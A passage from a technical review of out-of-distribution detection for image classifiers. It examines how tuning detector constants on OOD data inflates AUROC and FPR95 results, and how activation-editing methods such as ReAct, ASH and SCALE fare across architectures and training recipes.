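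Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) ran the broadest of the early experiments in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They compared the usual evaluation, which tests on the same two datasets used for fitting, with their own protocol, which always tests on a third dataset. The usual evaluation allowed 46 pairs of datasets, and their protocol allowed 308 combinations. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing would score 50 percent.

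An ordinary neural network trained to separate the ID images from the OOD images was almost perfect on the two datasets it had learned from, but its average accuracy fell to 68 percent on a third. Shafaei and colleagues found that evaluating with two datasets overestimated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the OOD data. ODIN did best on the larger, more realistic images, but its average accuracy was below 80 percent.

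These numbers are not directly comparable with AUROC because Shafaei and colleagues also fitted the decision threshold on the OOD tuning data. A detector could lose accuracy because its threshold was wrong for the new dataset, even if it still ranked the images well. The 308 combinations are not independent tests, since they all reuse the same seven image datasets and two kinds of noise.

Tajwar and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by using AUROC. For each of their 16 pairs, they tried 44 combinations of ODIN's temperature and pixel shift and kept the one that scored best on the test images. The table compares these tuned results for the CIFAR-100 classifier with those for a fixed temperature of 1000 and no pixel shift.

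| OOD dataset | Best temperature | Best pixel shift | AUROC, fixed setting | AUROC, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1000 | 0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| STL-10 | 1000 | 0 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 0.005 | 83.1 | 90.1 |
| LSUN | 10 | 0.005 | 84.7 | 91.5 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.01 | 81.2 | 96.2 |

A gain of 15 points on SVHN is too large to be luck. With a standard error of 0.27 points, picking the best of 44 independent and equally good settings would add about 0.6 points. The gain comes from the dataset, because the pixel shift that helps on SVHN doesn't help on CIFAR-10 or STL-10. Tajwar and colleagues warn that a badly chosen shift can make ODIN worse than the plain softmax score, and they saw no principled way to choose one without OOD data.

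Tuning on each test set also changed how ODIN compared with the Mahalanobis detector, whose pixel shift was tuned in the same way. The two detectors switched order on three of the 16 pairs. For the CIFAR-100 classifier and SVHN, for example, the Mahalanobis detector led by 6.9 points when both used fixed settings, but ODIN led by 1.9 points after tuning.

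## How much tuning on OOD data inflates a result

The 15 points that ODIN gained on SVHN came from choosing its constants on the test images. Lee and Kang measured the effect of a less extreme practice, target tuning, which keeps the tuning and test images separate but takes both from the same dataset. They used 11 public ImageNet classifiers and trained six architectures on CIFAR-100, three times each.

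### Two protocols with the same test images

Lee and Kang split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and every OOD dataset into a fitting half and a scoring half. They fit the detector on A plus some OOD images, then compute AUROC on B and the scoring half of one OOD dataset, the target. Only the source of the OOD images used for fitting differs between the two protocols:

- In the within protocol, they come from the fitting half of the target dataset.
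- In the hold-out protocol, they come from the fitting halves of all the other OOD datasets.

Inflation is the within AUROC minus the hold-out AUROC, averaged over all the datasets as targets.

Textures, for example, has 5,640 images. The within protocol fits the detector on 2,820 of them, and the hold-out protocol fits it on about 41,000 images from the other four ImageNet OOD sets. Both detectors then score the remaining 2,820 texture images. If their AUROCs were 95 and 92 percent, the inflation on Textures would be 3 points. A shortage of OOD images could not explain this gap, since the hold-out fit has far more of them. (SSB-hard is the exception, because it is larger than the other four sets combined.)

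The fits use squared Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far an image's features lie from each class average, relative to the usual spread of features within classes. The smallest fit tunes only α in the score described earlier, which is the nearest distance minus α times the variance of all the distances. Kim and Yoon (2026) introduced this combination, with the opposite sign, in *MahaVar*. They observed that an ID image usually lies close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. With three classes, for example, an ID image might have distances of 1, 10 and 10, and an OOD image 4, 10 and 10. The variances are 18 and 8, so with α = 0.1 the scores are −0.8 and 3.2, and the gap between the two images grows from 3 to 4.

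Larger fits assign weights to 13 summary numbers, which Lee and Kang call channels. The channels include the nearest distance, the energy score and the gap between the two highest logits. The widest linear fit assigns a weight to every penultimate feature, and the ImageNet networks have between 512 and 2,048 of these features. All the linear fits penalize large weights, and Lee and Kang choose the strength of the penalty without using the scoring halves.

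### From one constant to all the features

The table gives average AUROC in percent. Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| What is fitted | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, validation-tuned | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 | 80.74 | 80.73 | +0.01 |
| One constant, target-tuned | 89.91 | 89.39 | +0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | +1.53 |
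| 13 channels, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | +1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | +4.80 |
| 13 channels, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | +3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | +7.85 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | +7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | +19.82 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | +7.68 | 94.21 | 74.54 | +19.67 |

(In the first row, "within" means that the constant comes from the one dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation.)

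VarRatio, their score with no constant, reaches 89.13 percent on ImageNet and 80.84 on CIFAR-100. Under the within protocol, the linear fit on all features beats VarRatio by 9.78 points on ImageNet and 13.67 on CIFAR-100. On datasets not used for the fit, its lead shrinks to 2.52 points on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it does 6.14 points worse than VarRatio. A researcher who relied on the within results for CIFAR-100 would therefore choose the worse detector for new datasets.

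The gap is wider still in FPR95. The linear fit on all ImageNet features accepts 4.98 percent of OOD images as in-distribution under the within protocol, but 35.32 percent on held-out datasets. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 26.20 and 79.84 percent. A single target-tuned constant understates FPR95 much less, by 2.03 points on ImageNet and 3.42 on CIFAR-100.

In the linear fit on all ImageNet features, inflation appears on every OOD dataset, ranging from 2.76 points on OpenImage-O to 15.13 points on SSB-hard.

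### Class identity and parameter count

Extra parameters add some inflation, but changing the input while keeping 13 parameters adds much more. To test whether the inflation comes from overfitting by detectors with too many parameters, Lee and Kang kept the 13 channels as input on ImageNet and replaced the linear fit with larger and larger neural networks, up to 540,000 parameters. Inflation rose from 1.94 to 3.55 points, while the hold-out AUROC fell only slightly, from 90.15 to 89.81 percent.

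Their main control uses an image's distances to all classes and the squared length of its feature vector. One version keeps the distances in class order, so a linear fit can use the distance to a particular class, such as "dog". The other sorts them from smallest to largest, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Both versions contain the same numbers and use the same kind of fit.

To see what sorting does, suppose a toy classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck, and an ID image always has a distance of 1 to its own class and 10 to the other two. One OOD dataset contains images of wolves, which have a distance of 4 to "dog" and 10 to the other classes. Another contains images of buses, which have a distance of 4 to "truck" and 10 to the other classes.

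| Images | Distances to cat, dog, truck | Sorted distances |
|---|---|---|
| ID, average over the three classes | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 10, 10 |
| Wolves | 10, 4, 10 | 4, 10, 10 |
| Buses | 10, 10, 4 | 4, 10, 10 |

When the distances are listed in class order, wolves differ from the ID average by (3, −3, 3) and buses by (3, 3, −3). A detector that learns from wolves to treat a short distance to "dog" as a sign of OOD data will do well on new pictures of wolves and badly on buses. After the distances are sorted, both datasets differ from the ID images by (3, 0, 0), so a rule learned from one works on the other.

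Lee and Kang fitted the full lists (1,001 numbers for ImageNet and 101 for CIFAR-100) and 13 random mixtures of each list.

| Input | Inflation, ImageNet | Inflation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted, 13 mixtures | 2.27 | 5.65 |
| Class order, 13 mixtures | 11.45 | 17.83 |
| Sorted, full list | 3.11 | 6.83 |
| Class order, full list | 8.33 | 16.83 |

The class-order version inflates the result more than the sorted version on all 17 networks. On ImageNet, widening the sorted list from 13 mixtures to 1,001 numbers adds 0.84 points, while revealing the classes and keeping 13 mixtures adds 9.18.

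The full class-order list has 3.7 times the inflation of the 13 sorted mixtures, even though it is a better detector on held-out data (90.11 versus 88.52 percent). Poor detection therefore can't explain this difference, though it may contribute to the large gap for the 13 class-order mixtures, whose hold-out AUROC on ImageNet is only 63.68 percent.

The control varies more than class identity, contrary to what Lee and Kang say. Sorting also changes which rules a linear fit can express. It puts the nearest distance first, where the fit can use it directly, whereas no weighted sum of the unsorted distances can pick out the smallest one for every image.

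Class identity is sometimes useful on new datasets. With the full list on ImageNet, the class-order version has a hold-out AUROC of 90.11 percent, compared with 88.94 percent for the sorted version. When Lee and Kang fix the penalty on large weights in advance instead of tuning it, the sorted version has the higher hold-out AUROC, but the class-order version's result is still inflated more.

### Inflation as a length and an angle

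For linear fits, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation. It assumes that ID and OOD images form clouds with different centers but the same spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ. Let Δ be the displacement from the center of the ID cloud to the center of the target OOD dataset. A detector that weights the features by w separates the two clouds by

d′ = wᵀΔ / √(wᵀΣw)

which is the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 50 percent, 1 to 76 percent and 2 to 92 percent.

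The within protocol lets the fit find the best weights for the target, which are w = Σ⁻¹Δ. Substituting them gives

d′ (within) = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ) = ‖Δ‖

which is the length of the displacement measured in units of the spread. In the hold-out protocol, the fit knows only Δ̄, the average displacement of the other OOD datasets, so its weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δ̄ and

d′ (hold-out) = Δ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ / ‖Δ̄‖ = ‖Δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two displacements. The inflation on this scale is the difference:

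inflation in d′ = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

The cosine is 1 if the target lies in the same direction as the other datasets, in which case the hold-out detector loses nothing, and 0 if it lies at a right angle to them, in which case the detector does no better than chance. In the toy example, if we treat the spread as equal in all directions, the cosine between wolves and buses is −1/3 in class order and 1 after sorting.

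The next table shows the formula's results for two ImageNet fits with 13 parameters each, one on the 13 channels and one on 13 random mixtures of the features.

| Input | Length | Cosine | Predicted inflation in d′ | Measured inflation in d′ | Inflation in AUROC points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 channels | 1.61 | 0.891 | 1.61 × 0.109 = 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.94 |
| 13 random feature mixtures | 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.55 × 0.597 = 0.33 | 0.41 | 10.92 |

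The channels' displacements are almost three times as long as those of the random mixtures, but they inflate the result less because they point in nearly the same direction for every OOD dataset. The prediction is close for the channels and about a fifth too low for the random mixtures. Some error is expected because the prediction multiplies averages, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

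The formula predicts the gap between the two results better than it predicts either result. For the channels, the average AUROCs of 92.09 and 90.15 percent correspond to d′ values of about 2.00 and 1.82, while the formula gives 1.61 and 1.43. Both predictions are too low by about 0.39, so the errors cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

Predicted and measured inflation have a rank correlation of 0.973 across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network. The measured value is between three-quarters and five-thirds of the prediction, depending on the width of the fit.

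Thirteen random feature mixtures inflate AUROC by 10.92 points. The larger linear fit on all features inflates it by only 7.26, because its within AUROC is 98.91 percent and has almost no room to rise. In d′, the inflation grows from 0.41 for the mixtures to 1.44 for the linear fit.

Lee and Kang point out that a researcher can compute the formula from the fitting data without running the hold-out protocol. This saves computation, but the researcher still needs images from other OOD datasets because the angle depends on them. The formula also doesn't cover ReAct's ceiling or ASH's pruning percentile. Both methods edit the activations nonlinearly, and choosing these settings is different from fitting a linear direction.

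Inflation depends on how many other datasets are available for the hold-out fit. For the full class-order list on ImageNet, it averaged 13.65 points when the fit used one other dataset and 8.33 points when it used four, and it was still falling at four. A benchmark with 20 varied OOD datasets would probably show less inflation, but five or six datasets are too few to estimate how much less.

### How far the single-constant result reaches

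Tuning one constant on a designated validation set gave an inflation of −0.02 and +0.01 points. This is the most reassuring result in the study and the closest to normal practice, and Lee and Kang conclude that the procedure is sound.

The comparison behind those figures is weaker than it looks. On ImageNet, the constant comes from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets, so only the OpenImage-O result can benefit from tuning on the target. For the other four test sets, neither constant uses the target dataset, because one comes from OpenImage-O alone and the other from four datasets including OpenImage-O. If the benefit on OpenImage-O equaled the average for target tuning, 0.52 points, it would add only 0.10 points to the five-dataset average. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-100, where Tiny ImageNet is one of six test sets, is 0.26 points.

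The near-zero inflation therefore mainly means that tuning on one designated dataset yields about as good a constant as tuning on several pooled datasets. A constant can still adapt to its tuning data, as the target-tuned row shows.

The averages also combine networks with different results. The inflation of the validation-tuned constant ranges from −0.28 to +0.27 points across networks on ImageNet and from −1.19 to +0.52 on CIFAR-100. Treating the networks as random samples gives 95 percent intervals for the average of −0.13 to +0.09 on ImageNet and −0.63 to +0.65 on CIFAR-100, so an average inflation of half a point on CIFAR-100 remains possible. These intervals do not include the uncertainty from having only two benchmarks with one designated dataset each.

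It is also uncertain whether the result applies to activation percentiles, because α has a different role. It sets the balance between two Mahalanobis quantities, the nearest distance and the variance, which tend to agree. Kim and Yoon found that the variance was typically lower for OOD images than for ID images on every OOD dataset in both CIFAR benchmarks. They also tuned α on OpenOOD's validation images and averaged the results over three ImageNet networks. AUROC was higher than with the nearest distance alone by 1.52 points on SSB-hard, 1.36 on NINCO and 1.13 on iNaturalist, but by only 0.50 on OpenImage-O, the source of the tuning images. It did not change on Textures.

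This is good evidence that a value of α carries over between datasets, even though the choice of α affects performance. On a ResNet-50, raising α from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered validation AUROC from 92.75 to 89.30 percent.

Changing the percentile in SCALE or ASH has less predictable effects, because a higher percentile can improve detection on one OOD dataset and worsen it on another, as the earlier model of SCALE showed. Lee and Kang's comparison of detectors includes ReAct with a test-tuned percentile, but they do not measure how much tuning inflates its results under the two protocols.

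### Why tuning sets can still reorder detectors

Mondal and colleagues found that the top-ranked detector can depend on the choice of tuning data, which seems to conflict with an inflation of nearly zero. Their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet help reconcile the two findings. The table gives the average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO, neither of which supplied tuning images.

| Detector | Constants | Tuned on OpenImage-O | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial examples |
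|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-B | 1 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| VRA+ | 3 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 76.0 |
| ReAct | 1 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 76.5 |
| PLF | 7 | 76.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| Nearest neighbor | 1 | 71.1 | 60.1 | 71.2 |

(The OpenImage-O column follows OpenOOD's procedure, so small differences may come from the search for the best value rather than from the data.)

VRA+ ranks second after tuning on OpenImage-O, third on adversarial examples and fourth on noise. ASH-B and ReAct, the two detectors whose single constant acts on activations, change by about one point at most, which is closer to the result for α than to the large swings of VRA+ and PLF. Nearest-neighbor scoring is again the exception among the single-constant detectors, losing 11 points when tuned on noise.

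The type of tuning data matters too. Lee and Kang never tune on artificial images such as noise, so their results don't show how doing so would affect α.

Rankings are also more fragile than average results. VRA+ leads ReAct by 0.37 points after tuning on OpenImage-O, so a half-point change in either detector's result could reverse their order. The interval for CIFAR-100 includes inflation of that size. Several close detectors could therefore change rank often even if inflation for any one of them is near zero.

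The metric may make the disagreement look larger, because Mondal and colleagues plot the variation between tuning sets in FPR95. For the target-tuned constant, inflation in points is about four times as large in FPR95 as in AUROC on ImageNet, and about twice as large on CIFAR-100. But the metric cannot be the main cause, because the changes of rank in the table are in AUROC, and the validation-tuned constant shows no inflation in FPR95 either (−0.56 and −0.21 points).

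Results on radio signals also suggest that detectors with more constants are more likely to overfit their tuning data. In *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, PLF's performance fell sharply in one scenario, probably because its many constants had overfitted the class of signals used for tuning. When the tuning data came from the test distribution, increasing the share used from 0.1 to 1 percent helped every detector, and PLF's FPR95 improved most. Using more than 10 percent helped little more.

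In one experiment, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, tunes the temperature and pixel shift on 1,000 images from one OOD dataset and tests them on others. The false positive rates were quite similar whichever dataset supplied the tuning images. This is reassuring, but the experiment covered only three OOD datasets.

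## Whether a tuned constant carries over to another network or task

A constant tuned on one network can fail on another for two reasons. The new network may need a different value, in which case retuning solves the problem. Or the method may not suit the new network, and then no value makes it useful.

A detector may do poorly on a new network because its old value is wrong for that network or because its edit doesn't suit the network. Three results on the new network distinguish these cases: the detector with its old value, the detector with a newly tuned value, and the energy score with no edit. Suppose the energy score has an AUROC of 80 percent and the detector with its old value has 75. If retuning raises the detector to 85, only the value needed changing. If retuning raises it only to 78, the user is better off without the edit. Most comparisons across networks retune every detector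 for each network, so they show whether a method suits a network but not how much performance a user would lose by keeping an old value.

### Values that have to change with the network

The best clipping percentile for *Catalyst* differs between architectures, so Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) choose it separately for each network. In most convolutional networks, each penultimate activation is the average of a channel, a small grid of numbers with one for each region of the image. *Catalyst* uses information that this averaging discards. It takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each channel and, as in ReAct, clips these values at a percentile computed on ID images. It then adds the clipped values over all channels and multiplies the detector's score by the total.

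On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, adding the total to the score required a ceiling at or below the 1st percentile, while multiplying the score by the total worked best with a moderate ceiling.

The network's width is a likely explanation. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so with a ceiling of 1 the total can reach 2,048. ID images on this network have an average energy score of only about 17, according to Guglielmo and Masana, so the total would be far larger than the energy score unless the ceiling were close to 0.01. A ResNet-34 has 512 channels and could use a ceiling four times as high. Multiplication avoids this problem because making the factor four times larger for every image doesn't change how the images rank. How well a constant carries over therefore depends partly on the formula that uses it.

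The best choice of statistic also differs between networks. When Hassan and colleagues combined Catalyst with ReAct on the ResNet-50, the mean gave the lowest FPR95, 17.02 percent, compared with 17.64 for the maximum. On a ResNet-18 the maximum was clearly better, with 13.19 percent against 19.88 on CIFAR-10 and 34.66 against 41.93 on CIFAR-100. A researcher who chose the mean based on the ResNet-50 results would let through about seven more OOD images in every hundred on either CIFAR network than with the maximum.

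In related work, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, replace each activation with

mean + γ × standard deviation

where both are taken over the channel's grid. They set γ to 3.0 for CIFAR models, 0.5 for older ImageNet networks and 2.0 for newer ones, a sixfold range.

Grid size may explain some of this range. If a channel responds at only one of N positions, its standard deviation is √(N − 1) times its mean. That is 3.9 times the mean on the 4 × 4 grid of a typical CIFAR ResNet-18, and 6.9 times on the 7 × 7 grid of a ResNet-50. With γ = 3, the edit would multiply this channel's value by 12.6 on the small grid and 21.8 on the large one, so a smaller γ makes sense for ImageNet. Grid size cannot explain why newer ImageNet networks need a larger γ than older ones, since both usually have 7 × 7 grids.

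Hassan and colleagues reply that DAVIS still beats the baselines when γ comes from another group of networks. This is a good reason to use DAVIS when tuning is impossible. But a detector can beat the baselines and still perform well below its own best result, so the reply doesn't show that γ's value is unimportant.

DAVIS also has a version without a constant, which replaces each activation with the channel's maximum. On Swin-B, a vision transformer, Hassan and colleagues combined each version with nearest-neighbor scoring. Average FPR95 was 69.14 percent for nearest-neighbor scoring alone, 66.67 percent with the maximum, and 37.17 percent with the standard deviation, which requires the constant. Avoiding the constant would lose almost all of the gain on this network. The best detector to combine with DAVIS also depends on the network. It is nearest-neighbor scoring on Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B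 (a newer convolutional network), but SCALE on a ResNet-50 and other older designs.

Networks can share a value with little loss in detection performance. When Regmi used the same lower bound on AdaSCALE's percentile for all eight networks, average FPR95 rose by less than three points, but Regmi still tuned the upper bound.

### Methods that fail even after tuning

Guglielmo and Masana tuned several activation-based detectors for each of five ImageNet networks. The table shows the average AUROC over the five OpenOOD test sets. EfficientNet-B0 and the two ConvNeXt models are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

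| Detector | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no edit | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| DICE | 83.80 | 43.32 | 57.78 | 58.10 | 75.53 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 31.68 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |

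ASH-S drops from 89.68 percent on the ResNet-50 to 22.68 percent on the ViT, far below chance. SCALE drops from 90.42 to 68.64 percent, 3.71 points worse than leaving the activations unchanged.

ReAct drops from 87.15 on the ResNet-50 to 79.12 on the ViT. The energy score falls even further, so ReAct's lead over it grows from 3.12 points to 6.77. Clipping still helps on the ViT, but the energy score it builds on is weaker there.

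Guglielmo and Masana trace the failures of ASH and SCALE to negative activations. A ResNet ends with a ReLU function, which sets every negative value to zero, but many newer networks don't. Of ten highly accurate ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, only RegNet-Y-640 and ResNet-152 have no negative penultimate activations.

ASH-S and SCALE compute their multiplier from r, the ratio of the sum of all activations to the sum of the largest ones. When some activations are negative, the total can approach zero or become negative, so r no longer measures how evenly the activations are spread.

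Suppose a logit adds the first two activations and subtracts the last two. An ID image has the activations (2, 1, −3, −2) and a logit of 8. An OOD image has (3, 1, 0, −1) and a logit of 5. The next table shows the logits after each edit. If an edit uses a cut-off, two entries are above it.

| Edit | ID logit | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
| ReAct, ceiling 1 | 7 | 3 |
| ASH-P | 3 | 4 |
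| SCALE | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| ASH-S | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The ID activations sum to −2 and the two largest sum to 3, so r = −0.67 and SCALE roughly halves the logit. The OOD activations sum to 3 and the two largest sum to 4, so r = 0.75 and SCALE more than doubles the logit, which reverses the order of the two images. Pruning also reverses it, because it removes the −3 and −2 that contributed five of the ID logit's eight points. ReAct lowers only activations above its ceiling, so the negative ones don't change and the ID image still has the higher logit.

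The results suggest that pruning hurts ASH-S more than the ratio does. ASH-P doesn't compute a ratio, yet it does about as badly as ASH-S on the ViT and ConvNeXt-T, and worse on ConvNeXt-B. SCALE computes the ratio but prunes nothing, and it stays within ten points of the energy score on all three, possibly because these networks center the activation vector before the last layer. If the total is close to zero for every image, r is too, and SCALE multiplies everything by roughly 1. On EfficientNet-B0, however, SCALE loses 17.71 points, more than ASH-P does.

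Changing the design of a scaling method can still make it work on such networks, even though choosing a new percentile could not. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, a version of AdaSCALE reaches 82.43 percent on the ViT and 85.79 percent on ConvNeXt-B, well above SCALE and the plain energy score.

The claim that no value works also needs a qualification, because some values turn a method off. At a percentile of 0, ASH-P removes nothing, so it is identical to the energy score, which reaches 72.35 percent on the ViT. ReAct also reduces to the energy score when its ceiling is above every activation. A tuned detector should therefore fall far below the energy score only if the search left out the off setting or a harmful setting scored better on the tuning images. The search ranges that Krumpl and colleagues list for ASH and SCALE, for example, start at the 65th percentile. Adding the off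 setting takes one more evaluation and would guard against the largest drops.

### The same architecture can give opposite results

An architecture's name does not settle whether a method suits it. On Swin-B, Hassan and colleagues also found that ASH-S and SCALE collapsed, with AUROCs of 16.52 and 28.54 percent compared with 62.45 for the energy score. But their results for ConvNeXt-B look nothing like those of Guglielmo and Masana:

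| Detector on ConvNeXt-B | Guglielmo and Masana | Hassan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 59.36 | 87.33 |
| ReAct | 80.85 | 87.50 |
| ASH-S | 26.86 | 85.96 |
| SCALE | 65.22 | 88.14 |

The difference in test sets cannot explain the gap. The two groups share three of their five test sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), and the energy score averages 86.18 percent on those three in Hassan and colleagues' results. If it scored the same on them in Guglielmo and Masana's evaluation, it would have to average an implausible 19 percent on the other two, SSB-hard and NINCO, to give their overall average of 59.36 percent.

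A badly chosen constant doesn't explain the difference either, since the plain energy score has no constant to tune. The two groups probably used different trained weights for ConvNeXt-B or prepared the images differently. If the weights are responsible, whether ASH-S works or fails completely can depend on how the network was trained.

Across Lee and Kang's larger set of 11 ImageNet backbones, the highest softmax probability had an average AUROC of 82.01 percent. ReAct raised this by only 0.18 points, to 82.19 percent, even with the best clipping percentile from a search on test data for each network.

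This is compatible with ReAct's large leads over the energy score, because the energy score performs poorly on some newer networks. On Swin-B, Hassan and colleagues measured 62.45 percent for the energy score, 81.84 for the highest softmax probability and 85.45 for ReAct. Most of ReAct's 23-point gain on that network only makes up for the weakness of the energy score. Papers that compare an edit with the energy score alone can therefore overstate the edit's value to a user who could use the softmax instead.

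### 56 ways to train a ResNet-50

Krumpl and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. They kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training data (ImageNet) fixed and compared 56 networks that differ in how they were trained:

- one with the original recipe
- 15 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network
- 22 with various kinds of data augmentation, such as blending two images
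- seven with contrastive or self-supervised learning
- ten with newer recipes that combine several improvements
- one with random convolutional filters that stay frozen during training

The study ran 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets in four groups. It also retuned the constants for each network, because default values usually come from networks with standard training. The search covered six percentiles for ReAct, seven each for ASH and SCALE, and 42 combinations for GEN. Constants poorly suited to a network should therefore explain little of the results.

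They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. An interaction between network and detector means the best detector depends on the network. Suppose detector A scores 90 percent on one network and 70 on another, while detector B scores 70 and 90. Both detectors average 80 and so do both networks, so all the variation comes from the pairing, and neither the detector nor the network alone helps predict the score.

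| Source of variation | Share of variance in AUROC |
|---|---|
| OOD group | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Other interactions | 17.35% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The pairing of network and detector matters about three times as much as the detector's average quality, though chance accounts for a little of this. The interaction between 56 networks and 21 detectors has 55 × 20 = 1,100 free parameters, and the published test statistic of 8.47 implies that noise alone would produce about 2.5 of the interaction's 21.05 points.

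The pairing is a major source of variation in every case, but its share depends on the test data. It rises to about a third when Krumpl and colleagues leave out near-OOD data, on which most detectors do badly regardless of the network, and falls to 16.5 percent when they leave out far-OOD data.

SCALE still does best overall. Ranked from 1 to 21 on each network, it has a mean rank of 5.15, with a 95 percent interval of 4.08 to 6.22. GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in many layers, has a mean rank of 6.54 and an interval of 5.84 to 7.24. SCALE's wider interval implies that its rank typically varies by about four places from one network to the next, compared with fewer than three for GRAM.

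A mean rank also depends on which networks are in the sample. Five of the 15 adversarially trained networks were trained with very small alterations or none, and their accuracy is within 1.4 points of the original network's. Two of the augmentation networks have almost identical figures throughout the published results and may be the same network under two names. Networks that resemble the original therefore count heavily in the average, and the ten with newer recipes make up less than a fifth of it.

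### Are these detectors too specialized?

Krumpl and colleagues conclude that SCALE, ASH and ReAct are over-specialized to standard training. Researchers developed and tested these detectors mainly on networks trained that way, and all three perform best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50. If designers keep the ideas that work on one network, they fit the design itself to that network, and tuning a percentile later cannot undo this.

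The clearest evidence comes from three recipes that raise accuracy. MixUp trains on blends of two images. CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with several other techniques. For each, Krumpl and colleagues measured FPR95 with iNaturalist as the OOD data:

| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | FPR95, highest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
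| MixUp | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

ReAct's FPR95 rises from 16.75 to 88.55 percent as changes to the training recipe make the classifier more accurate. In the TorchVision 2 network, the activation vector is on average about a third as long as in the original network, and activations close to zero are about a hundred times as common.

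A ceiling with a fixed numerical value would fail after such a change. A ceiling set at a percentile adapts to the size of the activations but not to the shape of their distribution. For example, if 85 percent of a network's activations were exactly zero, the 80th percentile would also be zero, and ReAct would set every positive activation to zero.

The table suggests that clipping can still help when training changes. With MixUp and CutMix, ReAct accepts 17 and 12 fewer OOD images per hundred, respectively, than the highest logit does, about the same advantage as on the original network. ReAct does worse on these networks than on the original mostly because their logits no longer separate in-distribution and OOD images well. It does worse than the highest logit only with TorchVision 2, and even that may be due to the energy score it uses rather than the clipping.

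The average over all 21 detectors is also higher on the original network, at 89.07 percent, than on all but two of the other 55 networks. For TorchVision 2 it is 74.33 percent. A detector that does best on the original network therefore follows the general pattern, and some of its decline on other networks probably occurs because their activations carry less information about unfamiliar images.

The decline varies by detector, though. Relative to the original network, AUROC drops by an average of only 1.74 points for GRAM and 2.17 for fDBD, which uses distances to the classifier's decision boundaries. Both run on the same changed networks as ReAct and SCALE, so a general loss of information cannot explain why ReAct and SCALE vary so much more.

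Over-specialization thus plausibly explains part of the pattern, but the experiment cannot show how much. A sharper test would be to develop a detector on networks like TorchVision 2 and see whether it loses its advantage on the original ResNet-50.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested four differently trained vision transformers. Detectors based on distances or on correlations between activations still performed fairly well, while those that reshape activations got much worse. For networks trained with heavy augmentation or regularization, they recommend detectors such as nearest-neighbor scoring and GRAM, or a separate evaluation on the specific network. They consider the top methods on existing benchmarks reliable for networks with standard training.

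### New training data and repeated training runs

A method can also stop working when the architecture stays the same but the classes change. Guglielmo and Masana tested tuned detectors on ResNet-18 networks with three different ID datasets. These networks have no negative penultimate activations. The table shows average AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
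| Energy score | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 |
| ASH-S | 82.90 | 81.52 | 90.51 |
| SCALE | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.29 |

ASH-S and SCALE beat the energy score on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but on CIFAR-10 ASH-S loses to it by 7.10 points and SCALE by 4.82. SCALE does worse than the energy score on all six CIFAR-10 test sets, so its loss there is not due to one unusual set.

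Guglielmo and Masana point to SCALE's condition on the ratio of mean to standard deviation, which fails in three of the four main OpenOOD setups. But SCALE beats the energy score in three of the four, so it helps in at least two setups where the condition fails. The condition therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and a user cannot decide whether to use SCALE by checking this ratio alone.

The size of the loss also varies between CIFAR-10 networks. In Guglielmo and Masana's results, SCALE's average FPR95 was 71.77 percent, 23.53 points worse than the energy score's. On Regmi's two CIFAR-10 networks, SCALE and the energy score were within 1.5 points of each other.

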